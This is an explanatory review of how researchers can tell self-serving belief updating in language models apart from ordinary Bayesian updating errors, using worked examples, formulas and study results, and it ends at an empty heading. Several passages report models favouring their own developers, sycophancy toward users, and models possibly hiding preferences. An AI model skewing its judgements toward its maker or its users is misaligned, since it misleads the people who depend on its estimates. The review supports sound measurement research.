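# Telling self-serving belief updating from ordinary updating errors in language models

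## What is the problem, and what does a reader need to know first?

Self-serving belief updating means revising a belief further after good news about oneself than after equally strong bad news. Psychologists and economists have argued since 2011 over whether people do it. Researchers can now test for it in large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking a model for a probability, showing it some evidence and asking again. But models make ordinary mistakes with evidence even on subjects that have nothing to do with them, and some of these mistakes produce the same pattern of answers as self-serving updating would.

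Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is that a rival system is better than the model itself, then shows it a test report. The model's estimate falls by 12 percentage points when the report favours the model, but rises by only 6 when the report favours the rival. This difference suggests self-interest, but it could have other causes. The report favouring the model may have been better evidence because it included more tests. The model's initial estimate may have been close to 100%, leaving little room for it to rise. Or the model may lower its estimates more than it raises them, whatever the question.

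A model can update more in one direction than the other even when it has nothing to gain from the answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked a model for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then altered the breathing measurements in the record. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while matched improvements lowered it by 26. Dividing each shift in the estimate by the room left on the scale slightly reversed the gap for subtle changes in the measurements, but the gap remained for moderate and strong ones. A larger response to deterioration may be medically justified.

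Separate evidence suggests that some models favour their makers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower chances when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 unflattering news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more kindly than other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no sign of this. The results for OpenAI's models differ between the two studies, possibly because the tasks are so different.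 Both studies compare answers about different companies. A model could favour its maker in those answers and still respond evenly to new evidence, so updating has to be measured separately.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct size for a change of mind. It is easiest to use with odds: a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4. The model's probability before it sees the evidence is its prior, its probability afterwards is its posterior, and the piece of evidence is a signal. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

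posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) retells an example that the psychologist Ward Edwards gave in 1968. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, a second urn holds the reverse, and someone picks an urn at random. Before any draw, the odds that it is the mostly red urn are 1, a probability of 50%. A red chip is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as probable from that urn as from the other, so one red draw raises the odds to 2.33, or 70%. A second red draw raises them to 5.44, or 84%. The two chips are equally strong evidence, but the first raises the probability by 20 points and the second by 14.

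Logarithms get rid of this unevenness. On the scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplication becomes addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log(likelihood ratio)

With natural logarithms, each red chip adds 0.85 to the log odds and each blue chip subtracts 0.85, whatever the model's current estimate. Edwards's own question had twelve draws, eight red and four blue. The four blues cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds add 3.39, so the correct answer is 97%. Edwards reported that most people say about 70% or 80%.

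Suppose the model in the example with the rival began at 90%, and each report had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the direction it pointed. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 9 by 2.5 after the unfavourable report, which raises the probability 6 points to 96%. It divides them by 2.5 after the favourable report, which lowers the probability 12 points to 78%. So a flawless reasoner with no stake in the outcome could have given the same answers that looked self-serving.

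### Errors that need no motive

Neither people nor models follow the rule exactly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models come fairly close to it but depart from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt tells them to apply it. A standard way to describe such departures, which Benjamin traces to the economist David Grether's work of 1980, puts a weight on each term:

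new log odds = δ × old log odds + γ × log(likelihood ratio)

Responsiveness, γ, is the fraction of the Bayesian step that the model takes after a signal. Prior weight, δ, is how much the earlier log odds count when the model updates. Bayes' rule sets both to 1.

Conservatism means updating too little, which corresponds to a γ below 1. A person who answers 75% to Edwards's question has moved 1.10 in log odds instead of the correct 3.39, so their γ is about 0.32. Benjamin's pooled analysis of urn experiments with people gives an average γ of 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid for accuracy. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that every model it tested updated too little. But conservatism can't safely be assumed everywhere, because *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models inferred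 more from new data than a rational agent would.

Base-rate neglect is giving the prior too little weight, a δ below 1. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed two groups of people the same description of a man and asked for the probability that he was an engineer. One group believed he came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The odds in the two groups should have differed by a factor of 5.4, but the average answers were 50% and 55%, whose odds differ by a factor of only 1.2. This error pulls every answer towards 50%. With δ at 0.5, a model that starts at 90% moves to 75% after a signal that carries no information. If the question is whether a rival is better, that change favours the model, but the same change would occur on any question that started at 90%.

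Overreaction to weak signals means updating too much on evidence whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it often occurs alongside updating too little on strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. On the curve they fitted, someone who should move from 50% to 51% moves to about 52%, while someone who should move from 50% to 90% reaches only about 83%. Overreaction gives way to underreaction at signals that should move someone from 50% to 64%. If the reports favourable to a model happen to be weak and the unfavourable ones strong, a model with this error will seem biased in its own favour.

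Confirmation bias here means responding more to signals that agree with what one already believes. For example, a model that is 70% confident it has the mostly red urn might correctly rise to 84% after a red chip but fall only to 60% after a blue one, when Bayes' rule requires 50%. A model with this bias that already rates itself above its rival would respond more to praise than to criticism. Models do not always show this bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found something closer to the reverse. Advice against a model's first answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's, while supporting advice changed it only 1.10 times as much.

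These are all generic updating errors, meaning departures from Bayes' rule that do not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad for the model.

### Splitting an update into three parts

In log odds, the movement that a researcher sees is a sum:

observed update = Bayesian step + generic updating error + remainder that depends on the model's stake

The first two terms can account for a lot. Suppose the model starts at 70% this time, the favourable report moves it to 58%, and the unfavourable one moves it to 76%. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction. The table splits those two movements under two assumptions about the model's ordinary errors. Negative numbers are movements in the model's favour, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

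| Log odds | Favourable report (70% to 58%) | Unfavourable report (70% to 76%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed update | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Bayesian step | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Generic error if γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.87 | +0.17 | −0.39 |
| Remainder in that case | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Generic error if γ = 0.6 and δ = 1 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Remainder in that case | −0.11 | −0.11 |

If the model is somewhat conservative and also neglects base rates a little, nothing is left to explain. If it is equally conservative but gives its prior full weight, both answers sit 0.11 too far in its own favour. Put differently, it takes 76% of the Bayesian step on good news and 44% on bad news. That is a self-serving asymmetry: greater responsiveness to favourable than to unfavourable signals after the generic errors are out of the way. The two answers alone cannot separate these cases. The researcher has to learn γ and δ from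 somewhere else, usually from a neutral baseline, which is the same model's measured updating on matched tasks in which it has no stake. (A single regression can then estimate all the terms together.)

Economists reached this design while studying people. In an experiment by Markus Möbius and colleagues that Benjamin describes, participants took an IQ test and then received four signals about whether they had scored in the top half, each with a 75% chance of being right. Responsiveness was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad. The participants then did the same task about a robot's score, starting from nearly the same prior. The asymmetry vanished in the researchers' preferred sample, which left out people who had ever updated in the wrong direction, but with everyone included, responses about the robot were asymmetric too. Across similar experiments, Benjamin counts three papers that found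 a stronger response to good news, three that found a stronger response to bad news (one of them only where losses were at stake) and five that found no difference.

Psychologists disagree about whether people update asymmetrically even when they have no stake in the answer. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people revise their estimates of misfortunes, such as having a car stolen, more when the true rate is lower than they had thought than when it is higher. Burton and colleagues replied in 2022 that the same asymmetry appears for events that people find neither good nor bad, in which case optimism could not be the cause. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, then tested 100 new participants on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no asymmetry. They also reanalysed the earlier data with four other measures. In the pooled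 results, three of the four showed no significant asymmetry, but one still did. Both sides accept that an asymmetry that appears without a motive cannot be evidence of one.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applies the same subtraction to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A user's opinion may be real evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. The paper therefore compares a model's probability when the prompt contains no opinion, when an unnamed third party holds the opinion, and when the user holds it. It counts as sycophancy only the extra movement that comes from the user being the source.

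The remainder is evidence of self-interest only if the researcher has measured the other two terms well and excluded rival explanations. In the table, an error of 0.13 in δ was enough to create or remove the whole effect. Even after careful measurement, the remainder might still come from a favourable report that was stronger than the researcher thought, a difference in wording, or sycophancy towards a user who seems to like the model.

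### What "belief" and "self-interest" mean

In these experiments, a model's belief is the probability it gives when asked. Atwell and colleagues call such answers "behavioral commitments" and do not assume that they match any state inside the model; Zeng and Zhang use "belief" in the same way. The probability depends on how the researcher words the prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same sentence of new information as something "you learned" or something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the "you learned" wording moved the probability 2 to 9 points further, compared with typical movements of 16 to 29 points. Favourable and unfavourable signals therefore need the same phrasing and the same form of question, or differences in wording will affect the comparison.

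Self-interest here means only that a model has a stake in an outcome, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything about it. A model has a stake when the prompt makes the outcome better or worse for the model, for the role it is playing or for its developer. A favourable signal is one that supports the better outcome. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some support for letting the prompt define the stake, because it found that favouritism followed the identity that the prompt assigned to a model. Defining the stake this way also makes a null result hard to interpret. As Betley and colleagues point out about their own tests, a model that shows no bias may be keeping its preferences out of its answers, or it may have no preference between the outcomes.

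## What updating errors do models make when they have no stake?

When language models have no stake in a task, some update too little and others too much, while the best recent ones make almost no error if the problem supplies all the probabilities. Researchers therefore can't reuse a neutral baseline from one model or kind of task for another.

Tasks differ in how well researchers can determine the right answer. If a problem states the probabilities, researchers can calculate the answer exactly. If the evidence is a sentence about a person or an event, nobody knows its true likelihood ratio, so researchers can only check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. In forecasting tasks and games, researchers usually know how the data were generated, but the model has to infer it.

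### Problems that state the probabilities

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four recent models a more elaborate version of the urn problem. A statement has a 25%, 50% or 75% prior probability of being true. Two sources each issue three reports about it, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt supplies all these numbers. If the reports are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and six reports that agree should raise a probability of 50% to 98%.

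The study tested an instruction to count each source only once, but its results also show how accurate the models were without it. When the reports are independent, the instruction is bad advice because it makes the model ignore four of the six reports. A model that follows it exactly has a mean squared error of 0.044, on a scale where probabilities run from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 problems, and their mean squared errors rose by 0.044. Their errors without the instruction must therefore have been close to zero, so their answers were within about two percentage points of the correct ones on average.

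Smaller models did worse. The same instruction lowered GPT-6 Luna's mean squared error by 0.014. An error can't fall by more than its starting value, so Luna's unaided answers must typically have been off by about 12 points or more. The instruction lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 when the three reports from each source were copies of one another, which implies unaided errors of about 17 points or more. Haiku had probably counted the copies as new evidence. A model that does this could look self-serving if only the favourable reports in an experiment repeated one another.

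Accuracy also depends on whether the model works through the problem before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and asked models to identify one from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the prior and every distribution needed for the calculation. When five models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities were far from the correct ones after only a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much probability in some cases and too little in others. Three of the five models also had a reasoning mode, and their answers were close to exact when it was on.

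Some apparent updating errors are errors in the starting point. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and their departures from it came mainly from poor priors. Suppose a model starts at 70% but the researcher assumes 50%. After a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2, a correct update takes the model to 82%, which looks like more than twice the proper step in log odds. After an equally strong signal the other way, a correct update takes it to 54%, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. The researcher would see a large asymmetry in a model that had updated perfectly, so asking for the prior is essential.

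### Verbal evidence

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* deals with the missing likelihood ratios by taking them from the model itself. Its measure is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Suppose the rival hypotheses are that someone is a nurse or a pilot, and the evidence is a sentence about night shifts. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Measure how probable the model makes "nurse" and "pilot" as the continuation of a short conversation. Their ratio gives the prior odds.
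2. Put each occupation into the text in turn and measure how probable the model makes the evidence sentence. The logarithm of that ratio is the expected update.
3. Put the evidence into the text and measure the probabilities of the two occupations again. The change in log odds since step 1 is the observed update.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, pieces of evidence and conversations (6,460 combinations in the paper). The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates.

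Coherence rose with model size. The coefficient was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.906. The test covered only pretrained models, which had not been trained as assistants, so the results may not apply to the models people talk to.

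A correlation ignores the size of the steps, so a model that always took exactly a third of the Bayesian step would score a perfect 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones measures size and corresponds to γ. In the ten models for which the paper lists it, the slope ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, which looks like strong conservatism, though part of this may come from the method. The slope was flatter when the evidence was less probable, and whole sentences are far less probable than the names of occupations. Random error in the expected updates would also flatten the slope, even for a model whose true γ was 1.

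Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use a different measure, the information processing gap. It builds on a 1988 result by the statistician Arnold Zellner, which *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains. An update takes a prior and likelihoods as input and produces a posterior. Under Zellner's measure of information, only Bayes' rule leaves no gap between the information in the input and the information in the output.

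To calculate the gap, the researcher asks the model for its prior over a set of hypotheses and for the probability of the evidence under each. (Chen and colleagues used four hypotheses, according to Filbry and colleagues.) Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the Bayesian posterior, b. The researcher compares this with the posterior that the model actually reports, q:

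gap = sum over the hypotheses of q × log(q/b)

If a model gives two hypotheses a prior of 50% each and considers the evidence 60% probable under one and 20% probable under the other, the Bayesian posterior for the better-supported hypothesis is 75%. A model that answers 75% has a gap of zero. In log odds, a model that answers 90% has moved twice as far as it should, and one that answers 58% has moved less than a third as far as it should. Both have a gap of 0.07. The gap measures the size of an error but not whether the model overreacted or underreacted, so a researcher who needs γ has to go back to the probabilities.

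Chen and colleagues tried several methods of feeding evidence to models. With some methods, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was wrong, so exact calculation would have carried the errors forward.

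This result points to a weakness in both the gap and the coherence coefficient. Both take the likelihoods from the model, so they test consistency rather than accuracy. A self-interested model could judge unfavourable evidence to be weak, update perfectly on that judgement and show no error on either measure.

The way a question is asked also changes the size of an update. Jhang compared asking for a single estimate with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. The five-estimate format cut the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points. Its effect on the average movement ranged from a reduction of 13.7 points to an increase of 0.5, depending on the model. Jhang's materials specify only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so the study can't show which format produced updates closer to the right size.

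### Forecasts

Forecasting experiments more often find overreaction. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a task that other researchers had designed for people. The model sees 40 past values of a random series and forecasts the next two, then sees one more value and forecasts again. In some series each value is unrelated to the last, while in others every shock is permanent. If a forecaster reacts correctly, its errors are unrelated to its latest revision. But for each point that Qwen3-32B raised a forecast, the outcome fell short of the forecast by an average of 0.46 points in the series with unrelated values and 0.26 points in the series with permanent shocks.

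The model also extrapolated when forecasting stock returns. Its forecast for the next month rose by 0.39 points for each extra point of return in the most recent month. After training on actual returns, it instead lowered its forecast by 0.12 points for each extra point, because stocks that had recently done well tended to fall back.

Larger models may overreact less. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the same random-series task with an earlier generation of models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, while larger models from the same developers came close to the true persistence. The researchers also asked ten questions on which people tend to form mistaken beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right.

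*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found overreaction in every model and dataset it tested. Giving the models useful background information had done little to improve their searches. They may have clung to that information and ignored new data, or they may have overreacted to new data and neglected the information. To find out which, the researchers tested whether the direction of each model's next update was predictable. A rational agent can't predict this about itself, since it would already have made any change it could foresee. The models' updates were predictable in the way expected from overreaction, which ruled out clinging to priors as the explanation.

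In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) measured how much weight models give to different signals by adapting the Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining a running estimate with noisy new data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played either a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. Each forecaster began by expecting growth of 3%, then received one piece of news about its own income or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%. Over 720 trials, the models gave more weight to their own news than to national news in both roles, though the two weights were almost equal for DeepSeek-V3 as a household. GPT-4o as a household gave a weight of 0.65 to its own news and 0.54 to national news. Its estimated weight on the starting expectation was 0.48, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for the other combinations of model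 and role.

The experiment can't distinguish base-rate neglect from general pessimism as the reason for a weight of 0.48. The starting expectation was 3% in every trial, so a low weight on it has the same effect on the answers as pessimism. Good and bad news were balanced, but GPT-4o's household forecasts averaged 1.4%, and dividing that by 3% gives the estimated weight. The average fell below 3% because GPT-4o responded more to bad news. Two pieces of good news raised its household forecast by 4 points, while two pieces of bad news lowered it by 8. All three models responded more to bad news in both roles.

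Even this asymmetry may not be an error. If the models read the news as growth rates, +5% is 2 points above the starting expectation and −5% is 8 points below it, so the bad news was stronger. The experiment isn't strictly neutral either, because higher income is better for a household and higher profits are better for a chief executive.

### Hidden cards and hidden preferences

The clearest case of a model disregarding the strength of evidence comes from poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 probability judgements from Llama-3.1-70B in a two-player game and compared them with probabilities calculated from the cards and the opponent's actions. The model updated by roughly the same amount whatever it saw. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about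 0.06.

The model also gave "trash" hands a 17% probability when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, but the figure alone doesn't establish a low δ, because a model that gave full weight to a badly mistaken prior could produce the same answer. Models also don't always neglect base rates. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates when judging whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, although their posteriors were not exactly Bayesian. They then rated a person who made a parallel judgement as unfair and inaccurate.

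Other models learn from the first signal and then stop. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes experiments the two carried out with Linlu Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which flight the user wanted. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the user's choices kept improving and reached 81% accuracy, but the language models often made no further progress after the first round.

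The researchers then trained Gemma and Qwen models to imitate one of two assistants. One assistant knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Imitating the Bayesian program worked better despite these mistakes. Models trained this way agreed with the program about 80% of the time, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

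Training can therefore change a model's ordinary errors. It also changed those of Qwen3-32B, whose overreaction to the random series was no longer statistically significant after Gao and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts. Each new version of a model needs a new baseline, even if its name is almost the same as the old one's.

### Weak and strong signals in current models

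There is little direct evidence on whether current frontier models share the human tendency to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A proper test would vary the likelihood ratio from nearly 1 to well above 10 and keep everything else the same, much as Augenblick and colleagues did with people. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from 2024, behaves in a loosely similar way at poker, since a model that always updates by the same amount will overreact most to the weakest signals.

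Shao and colleagues tested current models, but their problems with independent reports contain no weak evidence. The six reports either cancel out or favor one side by at least two, which should move someone from 50% to 78% or further. That is well past the 64% at which people begin to underreact. The near-perfect answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models don't underreact to strong evidence when a problem supplies the numbers, but how they respond to weak evidence is still unknown.

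### Choosing a baseline

Sorting the results by type of error makes the disagreement between studies easier to see:

| Error | Where it appeared | Where it was small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Updating too little | Pretrained models with verbal evidence; models recommending flights after the first round | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with stated probabilities |
| Updating too much | Qwen3-32B forecasting; all models in the biochemical searches; Llama-3.1-70B at poker | The larger models that Bini and colleagues tested on random series |
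| Ignoring the strength of evidence | Llama-3.1-70B at poker (correlation of 0.06) | Pretrained models with verbal evidence (correlations of 0.48 to 0.74) |
| Neglecting base rates | Llama-3.1-70B at poker, possibly | Two models judging doctors and nurses |

The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference matters most. Qwen3-32B might overreact because of its size, its training or the nature of forecasting, and nobody has run all of these tasks on the same set of models. We also don't know whether the γ = 0.4 from the pretrained models applies to a current assistant.

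Even for one model and one task, the baseline can depend on whether the researcher asks for all the probabilities in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, which must follow rules such as adding up to 100% across a complete set of alternatives. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers broke these rules more than half the time in almost every comparison. Within a single conversation, the failure rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

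Researchers who ask for the prior in one conversation and the posterior in another may therefore measure inconsistencies unrelated to the evidence. Jhang and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* both collected their probabilities separately. Asking for both in one conversation reduces this problem, but the model may then stay close to its earlier answer. Researchers should use the same procedure for neutral questions and questions about the model itself.

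## Does explicit calculation remove the errors?

In recent models, writing out the calculation removes most of the errors that come from combining numbers, but far fewer of the errors in the numbers themselves. When the evidence is a test report or a news story, the model has to estimate how strong that evidence is, and correct arithmetic can't fix a bad estimate.

Any language model can write out its calculations before it answers. Developers have also trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length, often with a setting that turns the reasoning off.

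### The bingo cages

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave three generations of ChatGPT a task economists had designed for people. Two bingo cages, A and B, hold different, known mixtures of two kinds of ball. A hidden roll of a ten-sided die selects a cage, and the rule for the die sets the prior. If a roll of 1 to 3 selects cage A, for example, the prior for A is 30%. The player sees balls drawn from the selected cage and says whether it is A or B.

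In a second version, the player gives a probability instead. Two-thirds of the balls in cage A are light, compared with one-third in cage B, so each light ball doubles the odds of cage A. If the prior probability of A is one-third and the sample is two light balls, the odds rise from 0.5 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. A player who ignored the prior would say 80%.

The researchers scored players by efficiency, which is a player's chance of picking the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. Suppose the correct probability of cage A is 90% in one trial and 55% in another. A Bayesian picks A both times and expects 0.90 + 0.55 = 1.45 correct answers. A player who picks cage B only in the 55% trial expects 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35, an efficiency of 93%. A player who picks cage B only in the 90% trial expects 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65, an efficiency of 45%. Both players agree with the Bayesian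 in one of the two trials, but the second player's mistake loses far more expected correct answers.

The table shows the percentages that Mu and colleagues report. The last three rows come from 500 written answers per model in the version where players choose a cage. Another model, o3-mini, graded these answers, and the researchers checked 50 per model by hand.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
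|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency when choosing a cage | 84.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Efficiency when giving a probability | 75.0 | 93.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| Variation in the probabilities that the correct answers explain | 0.7 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 63.5 |
| Answers that ignored the prior | 82.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Answers with a wrong posterior | 98.4 | 72.0 | 21.8 | – |
| Choices that contradicted the model's own reasoning | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | – |

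All three models wrote out their reasoning, but GPT-3.5 still failed, so writing out steps is not enough if the steps are wrong. It usually compared the sample with the contents of the cages and ignored the die, which is an extreme form of base-rate neglect. Its probabilities had almost no relation to the correct ones, so it must have been making other errors too.

GPT-4 nearly always took the prior into account but made algebra mistakes. Most of these didn't change its choice of cage, which depends only on whether the probability is above or below 50%. GPT-4o made far fewer algebra mistakes but sometimes misread its own result. In one answer it correctly calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, or 62%, and then chose cage B. A limited test of o1, an early reasoning model, found an efficiency close to 100%.

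The researchers also told the models to give only their answers. They say this may lower performance, but their main findings held. Some of the progress between generations therefore came from better models and not just from the written steps.

High efficiency doesn't establish that γ is 1, because a player who says 60% whenever the correct answer is 90% still picks the right cage every time. Among the people who gave probabilities, one group overweighted the prior but had an efficiency of 97%, while another had roughly Bayesian but noisier beliefs and an efficiency of 95%. A researcher who needs a baseline for belief updating should therefore ask for probabilities and estimate γ and δ from them.

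GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and there seem to be no published bingo-cage scores for the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is Shao and colleagues' set of problems with stated probabilities. The strongest current models were almost exactly right on these, but smaller ones still made sizeable errors.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

A player in the bingo-cage task is given the evidence, but an AI agent often has to find its own. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the skill of finding evidence from the skill of interpreting it, using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then names the one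 that favours red.

Green is much stronger evidence than red in this game. A red result is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the button is the one that favours red than if it isn't, while a green result is 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as probable if it isn't. It takes three reds to outweigh one green, so a player who only counts colours will misjudge the evidence.

The researchers measured two losses for each player:

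- **Inference loss** is how much more often the player would have won by applying Bayes' rule to the results it had already seen.
- **Sampling loss** is how much more often it would have won with better choices of buttons as well. The benchmark for these choices was a program that the researchers had trained to play the game.

Reasoning mainly reduced inference loss. For each model, the reduction was about as large as the improvement in its overall success rate, while sampling improved only modestly. The best reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but the top quarter of human players still chose buttons much better than any model did. Models with little or no reasoning gained almost nothing from the extra evidence in longer games.

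The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of how each player combined evidence. One of its terms, β, describes how well the player keeps earlier evidence:

new total evidence = (1 − β) × old total evidence + evidence from the latest result

The factor 1 − β plays the same role as the prior weight δ. In the best models β was close to zero, so their δ was close to 1. With little reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had a negative β, meaning it gave early evidence too much weight. In one game the evidence favoured button C at first and then shifted to button A. The model switched to A when it reasoned at length but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly. If the early evidence in an experiment happened to favour the model, this error would look like self-serving updating.

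The game can't supply a value for γ, because players name a button and don't give a probability. A model that always names the likeliest button makes the same choices whether its confidence in that button is justified or excessive.

A model that chooses which reports about itself to open could collect a biased sample and still weigh each report correctly. To study updating alone, the researcher therefore has to supply the same evidence in every trial.

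### From arithmetic to likelihoods

Suppose a model's δ and γ are both 1 on urn problems. Given a written report with no stated accuracy, it still has to choose a likelihood ratio, and its log odds will move by exactly the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the researcher considers a favourable and an unfavourable report equally strong, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, but the model assigns 4 to the favourable report and 2 to the unfavourable one. Its log odds then move by 1.39 and 0.69, while the researcher expects 1.10 for both. Although the model's arithmetic is correct, its responsiveness appears to be 1.26 for good news and 0.63 for bad.

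Self-interest could explain this difference, but the favourable report might also have been better evidence, or the model might misjudge reports of that kind on any subject. The urn baseline can't separate these explanations. If the model makes no errors on urns, there is nothing to subtract, and the whole difference would count as self-serving. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that nobody knows the correct prior or likelihood in real decisions such as medical diagnosis.

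Explicit calculation can even make such a problem worse. In the doctor-or-nurse problem from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, the evidence is that the person recently performed surgery, and the models had to estimate what percentage of doctors and of nurses do so. In 99% to 100% of trials they put the figure for nurses at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 trials when it made these estimates first, but its median posterior was 95% when it made them last. The error was in the estimate of zero, from which Bayes' rule correctly gives a posterior of 100% that no later evidence can change.

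Reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement of evidence either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models about as much as sources with valid ones. A source that described unsound methods had almost no influence. Reasoning did change how much the models relied on sources overall, and Haiku relied on them less. A researcher who measured only the average response might mistake that for better judgement, though the model was no better at recognising impossible statistics.

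There is, however, some evidence that reasoning can reduce errors on verbal problems. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information overturns it. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning suppressed the bias. The problems are verbal, but each has a correct answer that the model can work out from the information given. Reasoning may help more with verbal evidence when the text determines the conclusion than when the model has to judge how strong the evidence is.

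Consistent probabilities can still rest on badly judged evidence, and current models are not perfectly consistent either. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for a political event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, but that it sometimes rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone.

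People's performance on urn problems doesn't fully carry over to other settings either. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Bayes' rule best described how 65.5% of participants updated when the problem involved urns, but only 46.9% when it came with a story. More people in the story version followed a rule that sometimes reset their belief to 50%.

### Crossing reasoning with stated likelihoods

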